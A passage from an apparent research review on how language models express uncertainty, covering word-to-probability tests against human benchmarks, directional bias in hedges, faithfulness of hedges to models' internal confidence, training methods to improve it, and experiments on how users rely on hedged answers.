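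The test would also need to ask about both success and failure. A model that calls success "possible" may have a positive directional bias, or it may just be optimistic. If it also calls failure "possible", that points to directional bias. If it calls failure "not certain", it is being optimistic, because it has switched from a positive phrase to a negative one and the message is still hopeful.

A third version could put "possible" or "uncertain" into the user's question. If the model's hedges follow the user only in this version, the model is probably copying the user's words rather than adopting the user's view.

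Researchers could start with the about 20,000 short explanations collected for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They could sort the hedges by direction without running the models again, but they would also have to record whether each hedge was about success or failure.

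## Tests of the probabilities that models and people attach to the same phrases

Models and users may also attach different probabilities to the same phrase. If a model uses "unlikely" for 25% and the user takes it to mean 15%, the user gets a lower number than the model's estimate, even though the model reported that estimate honestly. Researchers check for such differences with a word-to-number test, in which they ask a model what percentage a phrase stands for and compare its answer with the average answer people give.

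*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, from August 2026, ran this test on 19 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open-weight models such as Mistral 7B. The 11 phrases ranged from "impossible" to "certain", with "possible" and "even chance" near the middle and pairs of opposites such as "unlikely" and "likely" on either side. For each phrase, each model gave a whole number from 0 to 100 ten times without an explanation and ten times with a short one. The prompts defined both ends of the scale because some models had used high numbers for improbable events in early trials.

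The researchers took the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), which tabulates the results of 20 studies covering 52 phrases. Most participants in those studies were students, doctors, other medical workers or science writers.

The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and their probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. They gave higher probabilities than people did for both positive and negative phrases in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

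Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it led a few models to give wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano once concluded from its explanation that "impossible" meant 90%. GPT-OSS-20B assigned 1% to "almost certain" because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

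The 14-point gap for "possible" is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than it looks. Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception to the general agreement in their data, because some people put it near zero and others near 50%. If a quarter of people said 5% and the rest said 48%, for example, the average would be about 37%, though nobody gave that number. A model that answered 51% would be close to most of these people and far from the rest.

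Other groups of people also give "possible" higher averages. Norwegian students gave it an average of 52.6%, and the models would have shown almost no error if they had been compared with those students.

The benchmark is also old. Kucharski has released more than 150,000 judgments from an online quiz on probability phrases, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, which had over 5,000 participants. These judgments would make a useful second benchmark, although people who choose to take such a quiz may not be typical, and one in five participants rounded every estimate.

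An average hides how much people differ, even with perfect data. *Perception of Probability Words*, a smaller survey from the University of Illinois, lists a range of 10% to 30% for "unlikely". A model can't match everyone in that range, and a shift of a few points is small compared with the range itself. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024), Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues had people and GPT-4 put numbers on 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differed from one another, or less.

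The average reader is also not always the right standard, because a model that understood drug labels exactly as the public does would still misread them. The European Commission recommends that these labels use "rare" for side effects that affect up to 1 in 1,000 people and "common" for up to 1 in 10. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) reports that language models build on and amplify the public's misunderstandings of such terms.

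### Whether negative phrases shift more

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports a reliable upward shift for both positive and negative phrases, with or without explanations, although its abstract highlights "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions".

The difference between the two kinds of phrase is small. Without explanations, the models exceeded the human averages by about 2.1 points more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". A t-test gave a borderline p = 0.05. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, gave p = 0.067. The median difference was only 0.9 points, so a minority of models account for much of the average difference.

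When models explained their answers, the asymmetry was no longer significant. It shrank in 13 of the 19 models, and the evidence for this shrinkage (p = 0.006) was stronger than the evidence for the original asymmetry. The researchers call the asymmetry suggestive and note that 19 models are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

Another problem with attributing the extra shift to negative wording is that every negative phrase on the list conveys a low probability. The list has none near the middle, such as "not certain", so the shift might come from low probabilities in general. A model that gives slightly high numbers for anything improbable would also do so for "a small chance", which contains no negation. Testing both "a small chance" and "not certain" would help to separate the two explanations.

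An earlier study, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), doesn't show the same asymmetry. It compared several models with the 123 people in the Illinois survey. *npj Complexity* published it in 2026, but the models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old. The researchers put 17 phrases into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the event was.

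GPT-4 and people attached reliably different probabilities to 12 of the 17 phrases. Their medians differed by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". There was no difference for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even".

These differences were published without a sign, but the test statistics suggest that GPT-4 gave the higher numbers. Across all pairings of a person's answer with a GPT-4 answer, counting ties as half, the person's number was higher in only about 22% of pairs for "likely" and 25% for "unlikely". This agrees with the upward shift in the newer models. But the largest of these differences was for a positive phrase, so the two studies together give little reason to think negative phrases shift more than positive ones.

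### The complementarity gap

The August 2026 study also checked whether opposite phrases mirror each other. If "likely" means 80%, "unlikely" might be expected to mean 20%. The complementarity gap, D, measures how far a pair departs from this:

D = mean(phrase) + mean(antonym) − 100

The gap, D, is zero when the two averages add up to 100. For "unlikely" and "likely", people's averages add up to 85, so D = 85 − 100 = −15. The models' averages add up to 95.71, so D = 95.71 − 100 = −4.29.

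| Pair | D for models | D for people | Models' combined rise over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 | 1.9 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 | 2.7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 | 7.3 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 | 10.7 |

The last column is the first D minus the second. The 100 in each D cancels out, so the column shows how many points higher the models' total for the two phrases is than people's.

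People's gaps are negative because their positive phrases are closer to 50% in meaning than the corresponding negative ones. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz reported this pattern in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, except for phrases with the word "chance". For example, if "likely" means 70% and "unlikely" means 15%, they are 20 points above and 35 points below 50%, and D is −15.

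The models' values of D are closer to zero than people's because the models give higher numbers to both words. This isn't evidence of better logic, since nothing in English requires "likely" and "unlikely" to be mirror images. D also doesn't identify which word's number differs from people's. If a model put "likely" 10 points higher than people do and "unlikely" 10 points lower, its D would be the same as theirs.

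The two pairs at the bottom of the table rose by 18 points in total, or an average of 4.5 points per word. If the 2.1-point asymmetry covers the same four words, as the paper's description suggests, the models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" probabilities about 5.5 points higher than people did on average, and "likely" and "probable" about 3.4 points higher.

### Whether users will underestimate what a model means

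From these results, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* concludes that people will tend to underestimate a model's probability when it uses a negative hedge. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" would feel safer than the model's estimate justifies, and one who reads that recovery is "unlikely" would be too pessimistic. Kejriwal (2026) gives a similar warning in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, which discusses his study with Tang and Shen. In his example, a model uses "likely" for an 80% chance and a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

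Both warnings assume that a model chooses words by the same rule it uses to turn them into numbers, which may not be true. Suppose people take "unlikely" to mean 17%, while a model, when asked, gives 22%. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen when the model writes "unlikely" in an answer.

| | Model that follows its own definition | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Its typical estimate when it writes "unlikely" | 22% | 15% |
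| What it says "unlikely" means | 22% | 22% |
| What the user hears | 17% | 17% |
| User's error | 5 points too low | 2 points too high |

The two models would get the same score on the word-to-number test, but only the first would make users underestimate the risk.

The paper's round-trip experiment provides some evidence about which of these is more realistic. It has two steps:

1. The researchers give a model a number from 0 to 100 and ask for a word or short phrase that describes this probability.
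2. In a separate query, they give the model that phrase and ask for its probability.

The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers. In the invented example, the first model would go from 22% to "unlikely" and back to 22%, an error of zero. The second would go from 15% to "unlikely" to 22%, an error of 7 points. Each real model made 150 round trips.

A model that ignored the first number and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error, because it has a limited set of phrases and numbers to choose from. If it used k evenly spaced numbers, each would cover a band 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so the average error would be at least 25/k. GPT-5.4 used nine different numbers, so its minimum average error is 25/9, or about 2.8 points.

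| Model | Average round-trip error | Minimum for its range of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |

The strongest models are fairly consistent, so the numbers they give for a phrase are a reasonable guide to how they use it. However, their errors are about as large as the 3 to 6 point shift that is supposed to mislead users, and the published averages don't show the direction of the errors. If a model usually turned a number into a phrase and then turned that phrase back into a higher number, it would be using phrases for lower estimates than its definitions suggest, which would reduce or even reverse the predicted misunderstanding. If the second number were usually lower, the misunderstanding would be worse.

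The inference has little support for the weakest models. Four of the 19, including Mistral 7B, had larger errors than they would have had by always answering 50. For Mistral, the researchers couldn't distinguish the relationship between the two numbers from chance.

The first step of the round trip is also close to a test of direction, because the models could describe a known probability in their own words. The paper reports how consistently they chose a phrase but doesn't count the phrases by direction. GPT-5.4 nearly always gave the same phrase for the same number, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts. Their phrases for numbers between about 30 and 60 would be especially informative, though the models may have copied the prompt's examples, "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely".

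### Direct tests of word choice

In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models turn numbers into words. For each simulated prediction, they gave the model 100 estimates clustered around a known probability, such as 25%, and the model picked a phrase from the fixed list. The researchers then compared the known probability with the middle of the range that experts assign to that phrase.

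By this measure the models overstated likelihood, the opposite of the August study's prediction. Users who understood the phrases as the experts do would think the models' estimates were higher than they were. GPT-5.4 overstated likelihood only very slightly on average, because its overstatements and understatements mostly cancelled out. Its typical error in either direction was 8 points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models.

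GPT-5.4 is especially useful here because it was included in both studies and was among the most consistent models in the round-trip test. It showed no sign of a general tendency to use words that would make people underestimate its numbers.

The result doesn't rule out the prediction for "unlikely". An average over the whole scale could hide understatement at low probabilities, and ordinary users may not interpret phrases as experts do. The fixed list may also have forced models to choose phrases they wouldn't normally use. But the result does show that a word-to-number test can't replace a test of what models write.

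Giving the models the exact probability instead of the 100 estimates didn't help them choose better phrases. They therefore seem to have trouble putting the number into words rather than working it out. Tang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4. They gave it a sample of 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than chance, but it often kept the same phrase when the odds changed. Step-by-step reasoning clearly improved only one of the four measures of consistency.

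### How a model's own beliefs affect its reading

In real conversations, uncertainty phrases are attached to claims that a model may already judge true or false. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether that judgment changes the probability the model assigns to a phrase. The models they used are now old, but few later tests have separated the phrase from the claim as carefully.

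The researchers first asked 94 people in the United States about sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Participants estimated the probability from Maria's point of view. They could not know about the pets, so their answers mainly reflected what they thought "likely" meant. The researchers then asked ten models the same kind of question, with 14 phrases in total. GPT-4's averages differed from people's by a mean of 4.6 points, less than a typical individual's answers did.

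They then replaced the pets with general knowledge, using true claims and false ones. Maria used the same words in both cases, so the numbers should have been the same. The six models that best matched people gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. People showed a much smaller difference. In a follow-up with 400 science claims, the gap was between 6 and 17 points for nearly all the models.

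The size of the effect depended heavily on the phrase. It reached 49.5 points for "possible" but was about 5.7 points in most models for "uncertain". The difference may arise because "possible" can describe the facts as well as Maria's opinion. If Lima is the capital of Peru, then it isn't possible that Cusco is, so a model that gives a low number may be judging the claim instead of Maria's belief. This explanation is simpler than attributing the difference to direction, with "possible" being positive and "uncertain" negative.

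This limits what one can conclude from testing a phrase on its own. The average of 51% for "possible" in the August study may not apply when a model uses the word about something it has reason to believe or doubt.

Directional bias can also affect users who ask a model to summarise someone else's work. In June 2024, the researchers gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists considered a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT's headline for the first passage said that scientists "conclude" that climate change has human causes. Its headline for the second, which linked early vaccination to autism, said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The weaker headline may be more responsible, but a reader would wrongly think that the scientists in the second passage had expressed more doubt than those in the first.

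### How speakers of different languages understand model-written hedges

In most of these tests, the researchers chose the phrases, but Terranova, Birch and Ross, in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), had people judge hedged answers written by a model. The model, GPT-5 mini, answered multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi, at four requested levels of confidence. Ten native speakers of each language rated 80 answers. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability of being right that the model seemed to assign to it.

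The average range for English was 39% to 61%. Ranges in the other languages were also about 22 to 29 points wide, which suggests that people interpret a hedge as a rough range of probabilities rather than a single number. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than speakers of the other languages for the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers for the most confident ones.

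Terranova and colleagues interpret this as evidence of cultural and linguistic differences. That may be right, but GPT-5 mini wrote separate hedges in each language. If its least confident Italian answers expressed less doubt than its least confident German ones, Italian readers would give higher numbers even if they interpreted hedges the same way. Only seven to ten people per language remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, so a few unusual raters could also have affected the results.

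Some disagreements are more relevant to direction. Japanese raters split over "I can't assert it, but it may be A", which has a negative hedge followed by a positive one. Some apparently took it to mean almost no confidence, and others low or moderate confidence. English raters also split over "There's a chance this is correct". The study didn't sort the answers by direction, but these examples suggest that people can disagree about which part of a hedge matters most.

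Translating a phrase may change its direction as well as the probability models attach to it. When Tang and colleagues translated "we doubt" into Chinese, GPT-3.5's median estimate rose by 65 points and GPT-4's by 40. A common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". If the researchers used it, they may have turned a negative phrase into a positive one, in which case the increase would have little to do with how well the models understand probability.

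### How number shifts and direction can combine

A model can attach exactly the same probabilities to phrases as people do and still have a directional bias. For example, it could write "possible" every time "not certain" would fit equally well. A model without this bias could still attach the wrong probability to every phrase, as long as it chose between positive and negative phrases exactly as people do.

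The two can still affect the same user at once. Suppose a model estimates a 22% risk of a side effect, and the user takes both "unlikely" and "a small chance" to mean 17%. If the model writes that the side effect is "unlikely", the user's estimate is too low and the phrase draws their attention to the side effect not happening, both of which make the treatment seem safer. If the model writes that there is "a small chance" of the side effect, the user's estimate is still too low, but the phrase draws their attention to the side effect happening, which may make them more cautious.

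| | User hears a lower probability than the model means | User hears a higher probability than the model means |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative phrase** | Both make the outcome seem less likely to happen | They pull in opposite directions |
| **Positive phrase** | They pull in opposite directions | Both make the outcome seem more likely to happen |

When a phrase's direction and the shift in its number have opposite effects, they don't necessarily cancel out exactly. The average number shifts for common phrases are only a few points, which would matter mainly to someone close to changing their mind. In the migraine experiment, by contrast, direction alone had a large effect on people's advice.

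Correcting the probability a model attaches to a phrase may therefore not remove much of the effect of the phrase's direction. Even if a developer trained a model to use "unlikely" for exactly the probability the average user attaches to it, users might still treat the outcome as something that won't happen, as many people did in the sea-level experiment.

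## Comparisons of a model's hedges with its internal confidence

A word-to-number test shows what number a model attaches to "possibly", but not how confident the model is when it writes "possibly" in an answer. To measure that, researchers compare the wording of answers with the model's internal confidence. If the two match, users can learn something about the model's confidence from its hedges, although the hedges could still be biased in one direction.

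### How the comparison works

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used a typical version of the method:

1. A model answers a question.
2. The researchers ask it the same question 20 more times.
3. An AI judge checks each new answer against the original. A consistent answer scores 0, an inconsistent one 1, and an unclear one 0.5.
4. The model's internal confidence is 1 minus the average of these scores.
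5. The judge rates how decisive the original wording is, from 0 to 1.
6. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence. If the answer makes several claims, the researchers average the gaps.

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is "probably Canberra". Of its 20 further answers, 14 name Canberra, 4 name Sydney and 2 are unclear. Each Sydney answer gets an inconsistency score of 1 and each unclear answer gets 0.5, so the average is 5/20 = 0.25 and the internal confidence is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the judge rates the decisiveness of "probably" at 0.68, faithfulness is 1 − |0.68 − 0.75| = 0.93. A plain "It's Canberra" would have a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.75.

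The judge is much better at checking consistency than at rating decisiveness. In a later study that used the same judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the consistency checks agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 examples. The judge's decisiveness ratings correlated at only 0.68 with people's ratings of 800 texts.

To score a model on a whole dataset, the researchers sort its answers into ten bands of internal confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because the faithfulness of each answer equals its internal confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the bands. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence.

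That baseline is too low for a model that always hedges. If a model added the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75, even though its hedges would contain no information about which answers to trust. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by hedging more, without getting better at choosing which answers to hedge.

### Marker internal confidence

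Decisiveness scores depend on how people interpret a phrase. But a model might use "perhaps" only when it is quite sure, and a user who learned this habit could allow for it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan tested whether models have consistent habits of this kind.

Their main measure is marker internal confidence, or MIC. This is a model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses a given phrase:

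MIC = (1/S) × the sum of the model's internal confidence in each sentence containing the phrase

where S is the number of those sentences. If a model writes "possibly" in four sentences and its internal confidence in them is 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the MIC of "possibly" is 2.0/4 = 0.5.

The researchers calculated MICs for 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 11 datasets that ranged from trivia to science exams. They left out phrases with fewer than ten uses and sentences with more than one hedge, and treated the absence of a hedge as a category of its own. These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B:

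| Phrase | PopQA (obscure people and works) | SimpleQA (difficult facts) | HaluEval (spotting invented answers) | SelfAware (some unanswerable questions) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about a science question than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure author. On SelfAware, its confidence was almost the same for all four phrases. Even on PopQA, where its confidence was 16 points higher with "probably" than with "possibly", the standard deviation for each phrase was 16 to 18 points, so the two overlapped a great deal.

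The other models showed similar patterns. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's MICs averaged only 8% to 29% of their mean. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's MIC to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, the average error was 8 to 16 points on the same dataset and 12 to 29 points on a different one.

The researchers ranked each model's phrases by MIC and compared the rankings between datasets, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship. Eleven of the 13 models scored at least 0.68 when the rankings included unhedged sentences, which made the order of the phrases seem more stable than their values. Removing those sentences changed the result for most models.

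| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for every model except the last two, so much of it had come from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A user can learn more from whether GPT-5 hedges than from which hedge it uses. The exact figures may be unstable, however, because a rank correlation can change a lot when a model uses only a few different phrases.

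Larger models within a family used their phrases more consistently but didn't separate the phrases by confidence any better. In several models, MICs also tended to be higher on datasets where accuracy was higher. This may be largely because repeated answers to easy questions agree more often, which raises the MIC of any phrase used in those answers.

The prompt called for a "hedged answer", which may explain part of the crowding because it gave models a reason to hedge even when their internal confidence was high. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, with an internal confidence of 1. The model might use "likely" more selectively when users don't ask it to hedge.

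### Values for positive and negative phrases

Liu and Cohan report no separate averages for positive and negative phrases. Their data should allow the calculation, because their method groups variants of the same phrase but keeps "not certain" and "uncertain" apart. Their detailed table for Qwen3-32B has six phrases, all positive. A few example answers on PopQA give values for negative phrases:

| Model | Negative phrase | Positive phrases |
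|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Uncertain: 0.35 | Possibly: 0.50; likely: 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | Not completely sure: 0.26 | Likely: 0.81 |

Both models were less confident when they used the negative phrase. This may only reflect a difference in strength, since human readers in the pooled studies also took "uncertain" to mean a lower probability than "possible". GPT-5's value is more surprising, because British and Irish participants took the similar phrase "not completely certain" to mean about 52%, twice GPT-5's internal confidence. If that gap were typical, users would overestimate how sure GPT-5 is when it uses such a phrase. But this comparison covers one phrase on one dataset, and the participants were reading forecasts, not answers to trivia questions.

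Negative phrases also cause a measurement problem, because the judge checks each new answer against the whole original sentence, including the hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the internal confidence measured for that sentence was 1. The model may have named Belgrade every time, but an answer naming another city wouldn't strictly contradict the sentence either, so the judge could have counted that answer as agreement.

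The problem is clearer when a model rejects a wrong answer. Suppose it writes "It's unlikely that Sydney is the capital" and then answers Canberra all 20 times it is asked again. All 20 answers are consistent with the sentence, so internal confidence is 1. The judge gives sentences with "unlikely" an average decisiveness of 0.20, which would make faithfulness only 0.20, although the sentence fits the model's belief well. *MetaFaith* partly avoids this by having the judge extract the claims from an answer before checking them. A comparison of positive and negative phrases would need to separate hedges on the model's answer from hedges on the alternatives it rejects.

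### Attempts to make hedges more faithful

The simplest way to bring a model's hedges closer to its internal confidence is to ask it to express uncertainty. Without such a request, the 16 models in *MetaFaith* had average faithfulness scores of 0.36 to 0.54 across ten datasets. They often answered without hedging even when their repeated answers disagreed. Using the best of several simple requests for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

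Liu and colleagues then tried metacognitive prompts, which describe the model as well aware of its own confidence. The most successful version also included examples of hedges. To see what the description added, they tested prompts with the hedging advice alone. The table shows average scores on PopQA, with ranges where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored differently.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice alone | Metacognitive prompt with hedging advice |
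|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

At least about half of each gain came from the hedging advice. A model could score 0.75 by adding the same middling hedge to everything, and none of the scores exceeds that, so the models may not have become good at choosing what to hedge. People chose the answers over those from the simple request 83% of the time. But when Liu and Cohan used a metacognitive prompt with four models, the MICs moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

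Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's hedges match its internal confidence either. *MetaFaith* tested a method that other researchers had designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy, which asks a model for relevant facts and reflection before its answer. The method reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao and colleagues, 2025) belongs to a line of work that, according to Liu and Cohan, aims to match a model's wording to its accuracy instead of its internal confidence.

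Another approach is to train the model on better examples. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained models on answers with hedges based on the models' own confidence. The resulting hedges were well calibrated, particularly in answers that made a single claim. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced faithful uncertainty tuning, which adds hedges to a model's sampled answers and trains the model on the results. They aimed to make the model's wording reflect how much its answers varied, without changing the answers themselves.

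Steering changes a model's internal activity while it is writing. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji et al., 2025) uses steering to make a model's wording more or less uncertain. It does this by strengthening or weakening a linear feature, which is a pattern in the model's internal activity. Outside researchers can't use the method on closed models because it needs access to their internal workings. The method is also harder to extend to new subjects because it depends on probes, tools for detecting the feature that researchers must set up in advance.

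The largest reported gains come from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to attach a confidence number to each sentence. A model produced a group of answers to each question, and training favoured those whose numbers best matched its internal confidence. Training also rewarded accuracy, calibration and the correct format.

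The new element was that the model also predicted how faithful its own numbers were. The researchers scored this prediction as

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

Suppose a model's number is close enough to its internal confidence in four of an answer's five sentences. The answer's actual faithfulness is 0.8, but if the model predicts 0.6, then Z = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If the answer's faithfulness reward was above its group's average, training multiplied that advantage by 1 + Z, or 1.96. Among the more faithful answers, training therefore gave more weight to those with accurate self-assessments.

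After this training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaced the numbers with hedges. The table compares the results with those of other methods, averaged over ten datasets. It uses a revised faithfulness score, designed to be fairer to models whose confidence covers only part of the scale.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
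|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Metacognitive reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.61 and 0.70, even with metacognitive prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used only 2,000 PopQA questions, but the trained models also improved on mathematics and other tasks. They probably weren't just hedging everything, because on PopQA they did about equally well at every level of internal confidence, whereas the original models and those with faithful uncertainty tuning did badly when internal confidence was low.

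The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers devised the revised score and ran the competing methods themselves. In their test, faithful uncertainty tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points, which is hard to reconcile with the method's aim of leaving answers unchanged. The ten scores for the original Llama model are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older version of the score and picked the best prompt for each dataset. The measurement of Llama's improvement may therefore be less exact than the table suggests.

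Models that reason at length before answering are harder to assess because their confidence can change as they reason. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the method to seven such models and five tasks. It finds that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, can change internal confidence without a matching change in decisiveness.

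### Why a faithful model can still have a directional bias

The judge's instructions define decisiveness as how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments. "Almost no chance" is a firm statement, so it should score high by that definition. But in Liu and Cohan's check of 16 common phrases, it scored 0.03, while "almost certain" scored 0.93. The judge's scores closely followed the probabilities that people attach to the phrases, so they measure probability more than firmness.

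Two phrases that convey the same probability should therefore get about the same score, whatever their direction. If the judge scored "a chance" and "not completely certain" at the averages people gave them, 0.42 and 0.52, and a model's internal confidence were 0.47, faithfulness would be 0.95 for either phrase. A model that always chose "a chance" and one that always chose "not completely certain" would both look almost perfectly faithful.

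The check also included no negative phrases from the middle of the scale, such as "not certain", so it doesn't show whether the judge scores them as people do. If the judge scored them too low, training for faithfulness could create a directional bias. A model with an internal confidence of 0.5 would get a higher faithfulness score for "possibly" than for "not certain", and would learn to use the positive phrase more often.

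Methods for improving faithfulness have the same limit. Asking a model to match its hedges to its confidence doesn't specify a direction, and neither does steering its wording to be more or less uncertain. In fine-tuning, the model may learn any directional bias in the hedges that researchers add to the training answers.

Researchers could look for a directional bias by comparing hedges at the same level of internal confidence. For example, they could take sentences with an internal confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, keep only the hedges on the model's own answer, and count how many are positive. They would also need the same count from people describing answers they were about equally sure of.

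The two-stage method of Liu and colleagues would make such a bias easier to correct. The trained model produces only a number, and the rewriting model chooses from a list of hedges for that number. If the list for 0.5 contained only "possibly" and "perhaps", users would see positive phrases whatever the trained model had learned. Developers could change the mix of positive and negative phrases by editing the list, without retraining the model.

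## Experiments on what users do when a model hedges

A hedge that matches a model's internal confidence is useful only if users respond to it. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to help users deal with uncertainty in long answers, lists the responses that earlier researchers measured, including trust, confidence, reliance, agreement with the model, decisions and task performance. When studying directional bias, it helps to separate whether users accept an answer, check it, or act on it, because a hedge can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, someone who reads "I'm not sure, but these two medicines seem safe together" may believe the answer but still phone a pharmacist and wait before taking the second pill.

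### Relying on the opening of an answer

Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to phrases that GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models had often used. They invented an AI agent called Marvin that answers questions about capital cities. They picked the capitals that players of an online quiz find hardest, so that participants would have to judge by Marvin's wording instead of their own knowledge. Twenty-five people in the United States each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's ...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

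People relied on strengtheners 89% of the time, plain statements 86% and weakeners 10%. An answer with no hedge was almost as persuasive as one that claimed certainty. The table gives the results for some of the individual phrases. In it, 4% means one person out of 25.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's | 0% | Negative, then positive |
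| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% | Negative, then positive |
| I'm not completely certain, maybe it's | 4% | Negative, then positive |
| It could be | 8% | Positive |
| Maybe it's | 16% | Positive |
| I'm not confident, maybe it's | 20% | Negative, then positive |
| It is possible it's | 20% | Positive |
| It is probable it's | 24% | Positive |
| I think it's | 44% | Positive |
| I believe it's | 64% | Positive |
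| It is likely it's | 68% | Positive |

"I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It is likely it's" convey different probabilities as well as different directions, so direction may not explain all of the large gap between them. The yes-or-no choice adds to the problem because, if people rely on Marvin only when they think he is more likely to be right than wrong, they could rely on him much more often after a phrase that conveys 55% than after one that conveys 45%.

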